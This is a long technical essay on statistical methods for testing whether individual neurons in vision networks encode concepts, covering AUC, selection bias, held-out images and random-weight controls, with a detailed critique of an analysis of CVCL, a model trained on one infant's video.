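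It is safer to keep the number of foils within the number of images available. A rug image that outscores all 20 non-rugs in a small collection has an estimated F of 1, so its predicted chance of winning is 1 in any trial, even one with a thousand foils. Zheng and colleagues show that raising an estimated proportion to a high power gives biased extrapolations, even when the estimate itself is unbiased.

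### A good score can go with a poor detector

In a four-way trial, one image in four always shows the concept. Most concepts are much rarer outside the test. Ke and colleagues use a collection of object photographs with 200 classes, so if each class were equally common, one image in 200 would show a rug.

Suppose we use the neuron from the table as a rug detector, flagging every image whose activation is above the midpoint between the two means. Under the bell-curve model, it flags 81% of the images that show rugs and 19% of the rest. In 10,000 images, 50 of which show rugs, it flags about 41 images with rugs and 1,880 without. Its precision, the share of flagged images that show a rug, is about 2%.

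Raising the threshold to three standard deviations above the non-rug mean increases precision to 29%, but the detector then finds only 11% of the rugs.

The AUC is 0.89 throughout because it compares one target with one non-target, so it doesn't depend on how many there are of each. Hanley and McNeil likewise say of X-ray readers that the AUC measures only the potential for discrimination, and that the real mix of healthy and sick patients has to be considered separately. Correlation does depend on the mix. For this neuron, the correlation between activation and the presence of a rug is 0.66 if half the images show rugs, and 0.12 if one in 200 does.

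The low precision doesn't count against the claim that the neuron encodes rugs if that means only that its activation carries information about them, since a flagged image is still about four times as likely to show a rug as an image picked at random. It does count against "rug" as a description of what the neuron responds to, because about 98% of the images it flags show something else. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* traces most of the failures of measures such as AUC to rare concepts. The paper also tested how well each measure separated right from wrong descriptions of neurons whose function was known. Correlation did best, averaging 0.88 out of 1. The AUC used here, which the paper calls "inverse AUC", averaged 0.76.

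### How much five trials can show

With five four-way trials, a neuron that picks at random gets four or more right with probability 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ = 1/64, or about 1.6%. Ke and colleagues list 80 tested concepts. If all 80 neurons picked at random, about one would be expected to get at least four right. Three or more correct is much weaker evidence, since it happens by chance about 10% of the time.

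Five trials also miss many good neurons. A neuron with a true accuracy of 77% scores at least four out of five only 67% of the time. An observed score of four out of five has a 95% confidence interval from about 28% to 99%, so it barely excludes chance and leaves the neuron's true accuracy very uncertain.

These calculations assume that the trials are independent, which isn't true if they share photographs. The collection's 406 test items average about two per class, so if the targets come from these items, five trials have to reuse them. Suppose one of the rug photographs activates the neuron strongly because of its colour. It will tend to be chosen in every trial it appears in, and those results will look like repeated successes even though they all come from the same coincidence.

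The formula for expected accuracy shows how much this matters. For a neuron with no relation to rugs, and new foils in every trial, the probability of getting at least four out of five right is:

| Target photographs in the five trials | Probability by luck | Expected among 80 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Five different rugs | 1.6% | 1 |
| Two rugs, used three times and twice | 5.4% | 4 |
| One rug, used five times | 13.5% | 11 |

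Running more trials with the same photographs doesn't show whether the result holds for other examples of the concept. A thousand trials with two rugs would measure very precisely how those two rugs compare with the foils, but would provide almost no evidence about rugs in general.

The error bar should therefore reflect the number of photographs. Hanley and McNeil give a standard error for the AUC that allows for the reuse of each image in many comparisons. With p targets, q non-targets and an AUC of A, it is the square root of

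[A(1 − A) + (p − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (q − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (pq)

Q₁ is the probability that two random targets both outscore one random non-target. Q₂ is the probability that one random target outscores two random non-targets, which is the expected accuracy in three-way trials. You can estimate both from the data or approximate them with Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). Hanley and McNeil found that the standard error hardly depended on the shape of the distributions.

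For an AUC of 0.89 and 400 non-rug photographs, the standard error is about 0.15 with two rug photographs, 0.05 with 17 (roughly the number per class in the full collection) and 0.03 with 50. Increasing the non-rugs from 400 to 4,000 makes almost no difference, because most of the error comes from having so few rugs. With only two rugs, the standard error is a rough guide, since the estimate can't go above 1 and its errors are lopsided.

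Using every comparison also requires fewer images than running separate trials. In Hanley and McNeil's example, a radiologist rated 109 brain scans, one at a time, for how abnormal they looked. The ratings gave an AUC of 0.893 with a standard error of 0.032. Hanley and McNeil calculate that two-way trials with new images each time would have needed 100 pairs, or 200 scans, to get about the same precision.

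Comparing two neurons takes more images than measuring one. Hanley and McNeil calculate that a researcher needs 176 targets and 176 non-targets for each neuron to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between AUCs of 0.825 and 0.90, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. That figure assumes each neuron is tested on a separate set of images. If both are tested on the same photographs, as they normally would be, a paired test needs fewer.

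### Averages over concepts

An overall score of 77% could come from 80 neurons that are each right 77% of the time, or from 55 that are always right and 25 that perform at chance, because (55 × 1 + 25 × 0.25) / 80 is also about 77%. In the second case, nearly a third of the supposed concept neurons have nothing to do with their concepts, which the average doesn't show. Using more images per trial would separate the two cases. With 32 images, the 80 similar neurons would average about 40% under the bell-curve model, and the mixed group about 70%.

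Converting an average to an AUC also gives the wrong value. For the mixed group, it gives 0.89, but the mean AUC is 0.84. If an average is needed at all, it is better to calculate the AUC for each concept and then average.

An error bar on the overall score can understate the uncertainty. Ke and colleagues report ±0.40 percentage points without defining it. A single set of 400 independent trials with 77% correct would have a standard error of about 2 points, so the ±0.40 probably comes from repeating the test with new random trials. Repeating the test shows how much the score depends on the random draw of trials, but it leaves out the uncertainty from having few photographs and a limited list of concepts. For example, if the scores of individual concepts had a standard deviation of 30 points, the average over 80 concepts would have a standard error of 3.4 points as an estimate for similar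 concepts outside the list.

### What to report for each concept

The most useful single number for a concept is its AUC, reported with a standard error and the number of target photographs used. The exact n-way accuracy and the chance level should also be reported, both for the n used in the trials and for at least one larger n. If the experimenter samples trials, the number of trials and the number of different targets both matter.

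Neither figure shows how the neuron behaves when the concept is rare, so the report should also include either the correlation, or the precision and the share of targets found at a stated threshold. In both cases, the report should state the assumed frequency of the concept, because the same neuron at the same threshold can have a precision of 2% when the concept appears in one image in 200 and 81% when it appears in one in two.

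All these numbers will be too high if the experimenter picked the neuron from thousands because it did well on the same images, so each entry should include which images were used to choose the neuron. The list should also include concepts that were never assigned a neuron, marked as untested.

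## A complete run on a model trained on one infant's video

Ke and colleagues ran the whole procedure on CVCL (Child's View for Contrastive Learning), a model introduced in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*. CVCL was trained on about 600,000 video frames paired with 37,500 transcribed utterances. These came from a head camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The camera recorded 61 hours of video, roughly 1% of the child's waking hours over that period.

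### The model and its word test

Like CLIP, CVCL consists of two networks, a vision encoder and a language encoder. The vision encoder is a ResNeXt-50, a convolutional network similar to the ResNet-50. The language encoder is much simpler. Vong and Lake describe it as having one embedding for each word and averaging the embeddings of the words in an utterance. Training works as it does for CLIP, with video frames in place of internet images and the words spoken at that moment in place of captions.

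CVCL's ordinary test compares a word's embedding directly with those of four images and selects the image with the highest cosine similarity. On frames from the child's own recordings, covering 22 concepts, CVCL was right 61.6% of the time. A version trained on randomly shuffled pairs of frames and utterances scored 26.7%, which is about chance. On these familiar scenes, CVCL came close to CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images and scored 66.7%.

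CVCL did much worse on the Konkle photographs, the white-background collection that Ke and colleagues also used. Psychologists first used these pictures to study visual memory, and the pictures look nothing like frames from a head camera. On 64 concepts whose names occur in the child's transcripts, CVCL averaged 34.7%. It scored above 50% on 16 of them and between chance and 50% on another 42. The training data had 481 examples for "ball" but only three each for "desk", "fan", "kayak", "crib", "pizza" and "tricycle".

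Much of what CVCL lacked was a reliable connection between words and the visual information in its encoder, rather than the information itself. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* also reports that a linear probe, fitted to the frozen encoder's output with labelled Konkle photographs, scored 90.7%. The probe was trained on pictures of this kind, so comparing its score with the word test's is not fair. But it shows that the encoder's output already contained the information needed to tell the 64 kinds of object apart, in a linearly readable form.

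### The results

Ke and colleagues used 3,406 Konkle photographs from 200 classes. They labelled the neurons with words from a list of 30,427 and ran five four-way trials for each class that had a neuron. Many of the classes are never named in the child's transcripts. Ke and colleagues call these "out-of-vocabulary" and the rest "in-vocabulary", and they appear in the table as unheard and heard classes. The split is based on this one child's transcripts, even for networks that weren't trained on the child's data.

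| Network | What it learned from | Heard | Unheard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVCL | One child's video and speech | 79.50% | 76.81% | 77.79% |
| DINO-S | The same child's video, without speech | 77.53% | 77.96% | 77.65% |
| CLIP | Images and text from the internet | 91.59% | 88.66% | 89.79% |
| ResNeXt-50 | ImageNet photographs | 88.17% | 93.28% | 91.88% |
| Random-weight CVCL | Nothing | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

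DINO-S has the same architecture as CVCL's vision encoder and is named after DINO, a method for training a network on images without labels or captions.

For comparison, CVCL's ordinary word-to-image matching scored 36.18% on heard classes. It can't classify unheard classes because the language encoder has no embedding for words missing from the transcripts. CLIP's ordinary matching scored 97.42% overall. Reading one neuron instead of the full embedding lowered CLIP's score by almost 8 points but apparently more than doubled CVCL's. CLIP's words and images were already well matched, unlike CVCL's.

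CVCL scored 2.7 points higher on heard classes than on unheard ones, but this small gap is no evidence that hearing a word helped. CLIP's gap was slightly larger, at 2.9 points, and the ImageNet network scored 5.1 points higher on the unheard classes, although neither was trained on this child's speech. Differences of a few points can evidently arise because some objects are easier to pick out than others, or because a network happens to have a better neuron for them.

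Coverage is the share of the 200 classes whose names were assigned to at least one neuron. It was above half for CLIP and the ImageNet network, slightly below half for CVCL, and about 28%, or 56 classes, for the random-weight network. The random-weight network had learned nothing, but every neuron gets a label, so some get the names of objects by accident. A neuron labelled "rug" is therefore weak evidence on its own that CVCL encodes rugs, and most of the evidence has to come from the accuracy in the trials.

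Ke and colleagues also investigated why the infant networks lagged behind the other two. They used centered kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two network layers arrange the same set of images. CVCL's early layers resembled those of CLIP and the ImageNet network, but its last block of layers had very little in common with any layer of either. When they labelled neurons using the Broden dataset, CVCL had fewer distinct labels for objects and scenes than the ImageNet network, but a similar number for colours and other simple features. The comparison used ImageNet photographs, which are closer to the other networks' training data, but the result fits CVCL's lower coverage and accuracy.

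The paper's main conclusion is that the model has "developed understanding beyond linguistic training inputs." It compares the model with infants, who can recognise kinds of object before they know the names. The neuron scores suggest that CVCL distinguishes many objects never named in the child's transcripts, subject to the controls that such a test needs. Whether this understanding goes "beyond" the linguistic inputs depends on what the speech could have contributed.

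### Which classes the percentages cover

The published counts don't quite agree. Ke and colleagues list 31 heard and 49 unheard classes, a total of 80, or 40% of the 200, but "slightly less than half" would be well over 90. The lists also include the age at which people learn each word, so they may omit classes without a usable age. Either way, at least 100 classes had no neuron and don't affect the 77.79%.

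All 31 heard classes are among the 64 in CVCL's original Konkle test. The 33 left out surprisingly include shoe, bottle, spoon, bed, dog and cat, which are common in homes with small children. CVCL may still have neurons for these classes that were labeled with near-synonyms. But an overall score for "heard" objects that leaves out shoes and spoons is not a score for everything the child heard about.

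This complicates the comparison between 36.18% and 79.50%. The conference version by Ke and colleagues defines a heard class as one that occurs in the speech and was also found among the neuron labels, which would restrict both scores to the same 31 classes. Other details suggest that ordinary matching used a larger set. Its score of 36.18% is close to the 34.7% that CVCL originally got on all 64 classes. In a plot of trials with more images, the neuron method's curve for heard classes stops at 31 images instead of 32 because only 31 classes were available. Ke and colleagues mention this limit only for the neuron method, so ordinary matching probably had at least 32 heard classes.

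Even if the sets differ, the choice of classes can't account for most of the improvement. If ordinary matching scored 25%, which is chance, on all 33 classes without a neuron, it would have to score about 45% on the other 31 to average 34.7% over the 64. That is still more than 34 points below the neuron method's score.

A fairer summary would count the classes without a neuron as guesses. The neuron method would then score about 51% over the 64 heard classes, compared with about 35% for ordinary matching. Over all 200 classes, using the 80 that Ke and colleagues list, it would score about 46%. Unlike the published figures, these are estimates of how often the complete procedure would pick the right photograph for an arbitrary class, including those without a neuron.

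The improvement also doesn't mean that CVCL recognises heard objects better than its developers thought. The linear probe's 90.7% had already shown that CVCL's encoder could separate them. Ordinary matching connects the word to the picture through a link learned from as few as three examples. NeuronClassifier has a great deal of outside help, because it gets that link from CLIP and chooses the neuron partly with the photographs used in the test. The two scores therefore compare two ways of connecting a word to the same encoder.

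The limit of 31 images per trial implies that the foils also came from the 31 heard classes with neurons, because drawing them from all 200 classes would have allowed trials with 32 images. An apple neuron, for example, had to rank an apple above bikes and umbrellas, but never above a shoe or a bell. The classes with neurons may be more visually distinctive than the rest, which would make them easier foils, but checking this would require a run with all the classes.

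### What counts as an unheard word

Some of the 49 unheard classes count as unheard only because of how the collection spells their names. "Ceilingfan" is on the unheard list although "fan" is on the heard list, and "golfball" is unheard although "ball" was the most common of the 64 words in the original Konkle test. At least a dozen of the names are two ordinary words run together, such as "sippycup", "toyhorse", "watergun" and "recordplayer". The child may never have heard anyone say "golf ball", but a parent who called one a "ball" would have named it correctly.

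A stricter test would remove every class for which the transcripts contain an ordinary name, even a more general one. "Rug", "hammer", "calculator" and "stapler" look like better examples of unnamed objects than "ceilingfan" does. Even for these classes, the camera may never have recorded the object, and Ke and colleagues couldn't check because they didn't have access to the training video. A neuron that picks out staplers might have formed from footage of staplers or of other objects with a similar shape.

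### The missing score for random weights

The plot of trials with more images includes a lower bound, but the caption reads only "Random ones serve as lower bounds." This could mean random guessing or the random-weight network. It probably means the network, because the description of the experiment introduces the random-weight network as the lower bound. If the lower-bound curve clearly departs from the chance scores, it has to come from a network.

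The difference between the two bounds matters because guessing doesn't involve looking at the photographs, whereas a random-weight network processes them. Its neurons can respond to brightness, size or colour without having learned anything. If its "rug" neuron scored 60% in four-way trials, CVCL's 77% would be much less impressive than it looks beside the 25% expected from guessing. The main table of four-way scores has no row for this network. Ke and colleagues have published their code, so other researchers can run the comparison.

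### Speech had no effect on the neurons

The speech almost certainly couldn't have influenced the neurons, and comparing heard with unheard words is only informative if it could have. Vong and Lake explain that CVCL's developers pretrained the vision encoder on this child's video alone, then froze its weights and added a final linear projection to turn its output into an embedding. When the developers trained the model on frames and speech together, only this projection and the language encoder could change.

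The concept neurons come from the frozen part. Ke and colleagues describe the encoder as four blocks of layers, and their rug neuron is unit 167 in the fourth. The projection comes after these blocks. The rug neuron therefore has the same weights it had before CVCL was trained on any speech, and so does the apple neuron, even though "apple" occurs in the transcripts.

Replacing the transcripts with ones in a different language and retraining the final projection would not change any activation in the four blocks. With the same list of candidate words, CLIP-Dissect would also give every neuron in those blocks the same label, and the trials would have the same results. Ordinary matching would fail, because it depends on the words in the transcripts.

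This makes the claim about concepts "beyond linguistic input" true but rather uninteresting. Whatever these neurons encode developed without words, for apples as much as for rugs, so they don't separate concepts learned with words from those learned without them. The experiment tests whether training on one child's video, without labels, produces neurons that single out household objects. That is worth knowing, and the 77.79% result is some evidence that it does, though CVCL's language training plays no part in that result.

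The comparison with DINO-S can't measure the effect of speech, because neither encoder was exposed to any. DINO-S was supposed to show what the same visual experience produces without speech. Ke and colleagues take its similar score as a sign that different training methods can lead to similar representations when the data are the same, but a simpler explanation is that both sets of neurons learned from video alone.

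The two encoders might be the same network, since they have the same architecture, learned from video of the same child, and differ by only 0.14 points in overall score. The published descriptions allow for shared weights but don't establish them. However, CVCL scores 2.0 points higher on heard classes and DINO-S scores 1.2 points higher on unheard ones, and each difference is about two and a half times the combined error that Ke and colleagues report. If the weights and labels were identical, only the random choice of trials could produce such differences, so it seems more likely that the weights or the labels differ. Comparing the two weight files would show whether the networks are the same, but it wouldn't change the conclusion about language.

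Testing whether speech shapes visual neurons requires a vision encoder that learns from frames and speech at the same time. A variant of CVCL called "CVCL (Scratch)", which scored 58.3% on the child's own frames, may have such an encoder, as its name suggests. If so, its neurons would be a better place to look for a difference between heard and unheard classes. A model with the same architecture, trained on shuffled utterances, would provide the comparison.

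### The age at which people learn the words

Ke and colleagues also support their conclusion with data on age of acquisition, the age at which people typically learn a word. The ages come from an online survey in which adults estimated when they first understood each of more than 30,000 English words. The mean age was 4.99 years for the heard classes in CVCL and 6.82 years for the unheard classes, a significant difference (t(82) = 4.64, p < 0.0001). Ke and colleagues infer that the model has basic visual representations of concepts whose names children learn later, and that these representations could help in learning those names.

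The difference probably has little to do with the model. The transcripts record what adults said to a child no older than about two, and the words adults use with toddlers tend to be ones that children learn early. Dividing any list of household objects by whether their names occur in such speech would therefore tend to separate early words from later ones. Dividing all 200 class names this way would probably show the same pattern without running a network.

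A better comparison would use only the unheard classes, comparing the ages for those that got a neuron with the ages for those that didn't. If the model's neurons favoured objects that matter early in life, the first group should have lower ages. Running the same comparison on the random-weight network would show whether the labelling method alone favours certain words.

The ages are also rough. For some classes, Ke and colleagues had to use the age for a related word, such as "license" (8.70 years) for a licence plate and "poker" (9.10) for a playing card. People probably learn what a playing card is well before they learn about poker, and substitutions like these make the unheard classes look more advanced than they are. On the heard list, "bowl" is at 8.90 years and "sock" at 8.80, which is hard to believe for words that appear in speech to a toddler. The lists also differ slightly from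 the reported statistics. If this was a standard two-sample test, the 82 degrees of freedom imply 84 words, but the lists contain 80, and the 49 unheard classes listed average 6.67 years instead of 6.82. A few missing words would explain this and would hardly affect the result.

### Sorting pictures and learning words

An encoder can tell objects apart and still be a poor basis for learning their names. Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* by keeping the language training the same and changing the encoder. They used 2,441 hours of head-camera video from 48 children. Three encoders of different sizes had learned from about 1.7 billion internet images, and three of matching sizes had learned only from the children's video. As in CVCL, the encoders were frozen, and only the word embeddings and a final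 alignment layer learned from the speech.

The models then had to match 60 words to Konkle photographs in four-way trials. Accuracy was 81.6% with the largest internet-trained encoder. It was above chance but far lower with the encoders trained on children's video, however much speech the models received. The gap remained when Frank and colleagues used frames from the children's recordings as the test images, so the internet-trained encoders' greater exposure to stock photographs can't explain it.

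But all six encoders could sort the Konkle photographs almost perfectly in a test that used no words. Frank and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all the photographs in each category to make a prototype. A trial succeeded if a photograph's embedding was closer to the prototype for its own category than to the prototypes for three others.

The near-perfect scores are less informative than they seem, because each photograph was included in the average that served as its class prototype. An encoder that gave every photograph a random direction in a 1,000-dimensional space would still pass almost every trial. The Konkle collection has about 17 photographs per class, so the cosine similarity between a photograph and its own prototype would be about 1/√17, or 0.24, while its similarity to the other prototypes would typically be within about 0.03 of 0. Embeddings from real encoders are far from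 random, so the inflation is probably smaller for them. Leaving the tested photograph out of its own prototype would remove the inflation.

The difference in word learning doesn't depend on that test, and it is relevant to Ke and colleagues' suggestion that visual concepts prepare a model for learning names. CVCL's encoder, which learned from a child's video, is of the kind that did badly. It separates Konkle photographs well when a probe is fitted to it, but it supports only weak word learning. The speech is part of the reason. In an automated rating of Frank and colleagues' data, only about 10% of utterances referred to something visible in the matching frame, and training their best model on those alone raised its accuracy from 81.6% to 88.8%. But the encoders trained on children's video received the same speech as the internet-trained ones and learned much less from it. A rug neuron that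 is correct on most trials with white backgrounds may therefore be of little help when the word "rug" is spoken in a cluttered living room.

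## Controls for chance, selection and reused images

Ke and colleagues acknowledge that some neuron labels are spurious, and they offer the image-choice trials as a check on the labels. This check is partly circular, a problem neuroscientists call double-dipping. Ke and colleagues used the Konkle photographs both to label the neurons and to test the labels, and they don't describe keeping the test photographs out of the labelling. CLIP-Dissect labels a neuron "rug" because rug photographs are among those that activate it most. If the same photographs then serve as targets, a neuron that responded strongly to them by chance during labelling will do so again in the trials.

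### How much the choice can add

Imagine a neuron whose activation has nothing to do with what a photograph shows. Its true AUC is 0.5, but its measured AUC for rugs depends on where the rugs happen to fall in its ranking. With p targets and q non-targets, luck alone makes the AUC vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

√[(p + q + 1) / (12pq)]

The Konkle collection has 3,406 photographs, about 17 per class, so p is 17, q is 3,389 and the standard deviation is 0.07. A single meaningless neuron will rarely score above 0.64.

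Searching the whole network gives many more chances for a neuron to score well by luck. The four stages of a ResNeXt-50 have 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 output channels, or 3,840 neurons in total. The highest of 3,840 independent draws from a bell curve is on average about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean, which here gives an AUC of about 0.75. That neuron would be correct in about 53% of four-way trials with these photographs and 25% with new ones. The 53% is about halfway from 25% to CVCL's published 77.79%.

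The effect depends heavily on how many photographs of the concept the experimenter uses to choose the neuron:

| Target photographs used to choose | Standard deviation of the AUC | AUC of the best of 3,840 meaningless neurons | Its four-way accuracy on the same photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 97% |
| 17 | 0.07 | 0.75 | 53% |
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.65 | 40% |

These figures illustrate the problem but don't estimate how much CVCL's score is inflated. Neurons in a real network are correlated, so searching 3,840 of them gives fewer than 3,840 independent chances. With 384 independent neurons, the best AUC would be about 0.71 and the four-way accuracy about 47%.

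Ke and colleagues used CLIP to select candidate neurons, rather than searching for the neuron with the highest AUC on the true classes. CLIP scored how well each neuron's top hundred images fit the word "rug", and a neuron could be a candidate only if "rug" scored higher than more than 30,000 other words. This leaves far fewer neurons to choose from. The circularity remains, though, because CLIP's classification of which photographs show a rug is close to the true classes. Its ordinary matching was right in 97.42% of four-way trials.

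The illustration is too optimistic because its standard deviation of 0.07 is calculated as if the 17 photographs were unrelated, but photographs of rugs look alike. A neuron that responds to large objects may rank all 17 highly, so AUCs far from 0.5 will be more common than the formula implies. Such a neuron would also rank new photographs of rugs highly, so this problem needs a different control from the one for luck.

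### Held-out images

A neuron may be chosen by luck, so it should be tested on held-out images that were not used to label or choose it. With 17 photographs per class, an experimenter could use nine to label and choose the neuron and eight for the trials. The foils should be held out too, and different views of the same object should stay on the same side of the split. The experimenter can then swap the two sets and repeat the procedure. If the two runs choose different neurons for "rug", the choice was unstable. A stricter test uses images from a separate collection. Bykov and colleagues, for example, chose neurons with ImageNet and tested them on Caltech101.

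Even a real rug neuron will usually score a little lower on held-out images, because a neuron picked for its high score was probably also lucky. Suppose the neurons' true AUCs are spread around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.14, and luck adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.07. If both follow bell curves, on average 80% of a neuron's measured advantage over 0.5 is real (0.14² / (0.14² + 0.07²)). A neuron with a measured AUC of 0.89 would then score about 0.81 on new photographs. A drop of this size is normal, but a drop to 0.5 means the neuron was chosen by luck.

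### Random neurons and shuffled labels

As a counterpart to an infant study's salience trial, a researcher can run the same held-out trials with all the other neurons in the chosen neuron's layer. This takes little work because the activations are already available. If a typical neuron picks the rug in 45% of four-way trials, a rug neuron's score of 50% is weak evidence that it encodes the concept. But if a typical neuron picks a small, pale object only 10% of the time, a score of 40% for that object's neuron is stronger evidence than a comparison with the 25% chance rate would suggest.

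Shuffling the labels shows how much the search contributed, which a comparison with a randomly drawn neuron can't show because that neuron hasn't been through a search. In CLIP-Dissect, the experimenter shuffles the rows of the table P, so that each photograph receives the CLIP similarities and the class of another photograph, then repeats the labelling, the choice of neuron and the trials, using the shuffled classes throughout. The network, the correlations between its neurons and the list of words stay the same, so the shuffled runs give a better estimate of luck than the calculation with 3,840 independent neurons.

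If the trials reuse the labelling images, the average shuffled score is the score that luck and selection produce together. If the trials use held-out images, the average should be close to 25%, and a higher average suggests a mistake such as a leaked photograph or an unfair rule for ties. If b of B shuffled runs score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (b + 1) / (B + 1).

When each neuron is matched to the concept it classifies best, the chance baseline has to repeat that selection. Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues did this in *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), which examines models trained on protein sequences. They assigned each neuron to the concept, such as a particular amino acid, for which it had the highest AUC. For the baseline, they replaced each concept with an equally large random set of tokens and again kept each neuron's highest AUC. Scoring a single random set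 per neuron would have made the baseline too low.

Almost all their neurons scored far above this baseline, but it is easy to beat. With many thousands of tokens, the AUC for a random set is very close to 0.5, so a neuron can exceed it by responding to almost any property that the members of a real concept share. Shuffled photographs have the same weakness, because shuffling breaks up the visual similarity within a class. For example, a neuron that responds to large objects would easily score higher on rugs than in the shuffled runs.

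### Selective units in untrained networks

Testing a network with random weights shows how much of the score comes from the architecture and the photographs rather than training. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) found in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* that this share can be surprisingly large. They gave random weights to AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and showed it faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs, with the classes matched for brightness, contrast, size and position. They counted a unit as face-selective if its average response to faces was significantly higher than its response to every other class (P < 0.001).

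Across 100 untrained, randomly initialised networks, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer passed the test for favouring faces over all five other classes. Chance can't easily explain this, because at the test's threshold it would produce only about 22 units that favour faces over a single other class, and fewer that favour them over all five. The units also responded more to new faces, including faces from three separate collections, than to other objects, and more to whole faces than to scrambled ones. They would therefore pass a test with held-out images even though the networks were never trained.

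Besides face-selective units, Baek and colleagues found units selective for 39 of 1,000 ImageNet classes, including the gazania, a daisy-like flower. Classes whose photographs clustered together in the network's responses tended to have more selective units (correlation 0.59), and these classes were often objects with a simple shape. Similarly, the plain Konkle photographs may make some classes easy for a random-weight network to pick out.

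However, a unit in this experiment is one position in an activation map, while NeuronClassifier uses the average over the whole map. Baek and colleagues treated the positions separately because units sharing a filter differed in their selectivity. Averaging could cancel much of that selectivity, so the result shows that units in a random-weight network can be selective, but it doesn't predict how such a network would score in four-way trials.

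Counting selective units can also give the wrong impression of what training does. Networks trained on ImageNet with faces added had fewer face-selective units than untrained networks, but those units were more selective, and a classifier using them detected faces better. *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found that neurons selective for the number of items in an image made up 12.8% of the last convolutional layer in an untrained network and 9.6% in one trained to recognise objects. When the test used too few images, the untrained neurons had response curves like those of number neurons in monkeys. The 28% coverage of the random-weight network is also hard to interpret without knowing how accurate its neurons are.

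The random-weight network is a fair control only if it goes through the whole procedure, including its own labelling and choice of neurons. If it is scored on the channel that was the rug neuron in the trained network, only the trained network benefits from the search for a good neuron. Labelling neurons first also means that the two networks will cover different concepts. Searching for the best neuron for every concept in both networks makes their scores comparable.

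The control needs more than one random network. The number of face-selective units had a standard deviation of 63 across Baek and colleagues' networks, so a single network could easily have had 190 or 310. Ke and colleagues describe redrawing the convolution weights, but a ResNeXt-50 also stores averages that its normalisation layers use to rescale activations. If those averages still come from the trained network, they won't suit the random weights, and the control may do badly for that reason alone. The experimenter should recompute them for each random network.

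A high score from random weights undermines the claim that the trained network learned to separate rugs from other things from the child's video. Both networks may still have a rug neuron, in the limited sense that the neuron's activation distinguishes rugs.

### Random baselines for other interpretability methods

Recent work on language models has found that common interpretability scores often fail this kind of control. Much of this work concerns sparse autoencoders, small additional networks that re-express a layer's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, fitted sparse autoencoders to trained and randomised versions of the Pythia language models. A separate language model wrote an explanation of each feature, then used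 the explanation to predict which words activated the feature.

In many settings, the scores were similar for trained and random networks, especially in the larger models. When Heap and colleagues replaced the network's input with new noise for every word, the scores fell to about chance. The random networks were apparently passing on structure that was already in the text. The random networks' features were also simpler: they tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens at every depth, while the trained networks' features became less tied to single tokens in later layers.

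How the weights are randomised matters too. Heap and colleagues compared Pythia's actual starting weights with new random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones. On several measures, the network with the new weights was closer to the trained network. Running both controls would show whether a vision network's advantage comes from what it learned or partly from the scale of its weights.

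Other measures do distinguish trained networks from random ones. In *SAEBench* (2025), a probe fitted to a language model's activations was 94% accurate with the trained model and 84% with a random one. Most measures based on known labels scored the trained model higher, although one scored the random model higher, and the automated explanation scores differed only slightly. The image-choice test resembles both groups because it takes its neuron labels from another model but scores the trials with known classes, so whether it separates trained from random networks has to be measured.

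In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model trained but randomised and froze part of the autoencoder. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. When single features had to identify concepts, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. The equivalent control for a vision network would replace its neurons with the same number of random weighted sums of neurons from the same layers, then search for the sum that best detects rugs. If that sum did as well as the best neuron, the network might still separate rugs from other things, but there would be little reason to say that an individual neuron is specialised for them.

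### Colour, size and outline

A trained network can also do well on the trials for a trivial reason. White backgrounds make it easy to measure simple properties of each photograph, such as its average red, green and blue levels, the share of the picture the object covers, and the height and width of the object's outline. Each property can replace the neuron as the classifier. If the reddest photograph is the fire extinguisher in 80% of trials, 77% accuracy from a fire-extinguisher neuron is weak evidence that the neuron detects anything beyond red.

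The experimenter should select simple features the same way as neurons. This means choosing the best feature for each concept on the labelling images, trying both its high and its low end, and then testing it on the held-out images. Le and colleagues made a similar comparison, though without held-out images, between their best face neuron and the best of 100,000 linear filters. They also trained a one-layer network, whose best neuron reached 71% accuracy, compared with 81.7% in the full network. A handful of colour and size measurements gives fewer candidates than 3,840 neurons, so adding a few thousand random filters would make the comparison fairer.

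If a simple feature matches the neuron's score, the trials can't distinguish a rug neuron from a detector of large flat shapes. The match doesn't prove that the neuron responds to the simple feature.

### The number of concepts

When many concepts are tested, some neurons pass by luck, even on held-out images. At the usual 5% significance level, about four of 80 meaningless neurons would pass. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 80 concepts needs a p-value below 0.000625. Even a perfect score on five four-way trials misses this threshold, because a neuron that guesses at random gets all five right with probability 0.25⁵, or about 0.00098.

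The AUC makes better use of the photographs. With eight held-out photographs of rugs and about 1,600 of other things, a neuron needs an AUC of roughly 0.83 to pass the corrected threshold. With 17 new photographs of rugs, it needs about 0.73. A test based on shuffled labels needs at least 1,599 shuffles to reach the corrected threshold, because the smallest possible p-value with B shuffles is 1 / (B + 1).

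These thresholds apply if the experimenter wants to avoid even one false pass. If a few false passes are acceptable, the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits their expected share among the concepts that pass. Either way, the correction should count every concept the experimenter tested, including those missing from the final list.

### Control tasks when nothing is fitted

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes training a probe on a second task with arbitrary answers, to check how much of its success comes from what the probe itself learns. In the paper's main example, a probe reads a language model's activations and labels each word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other categories. In the control task, every distinct word gets a random category and keeps it wherever it occurs, so the probe can succeed only by memorising each word's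 category.

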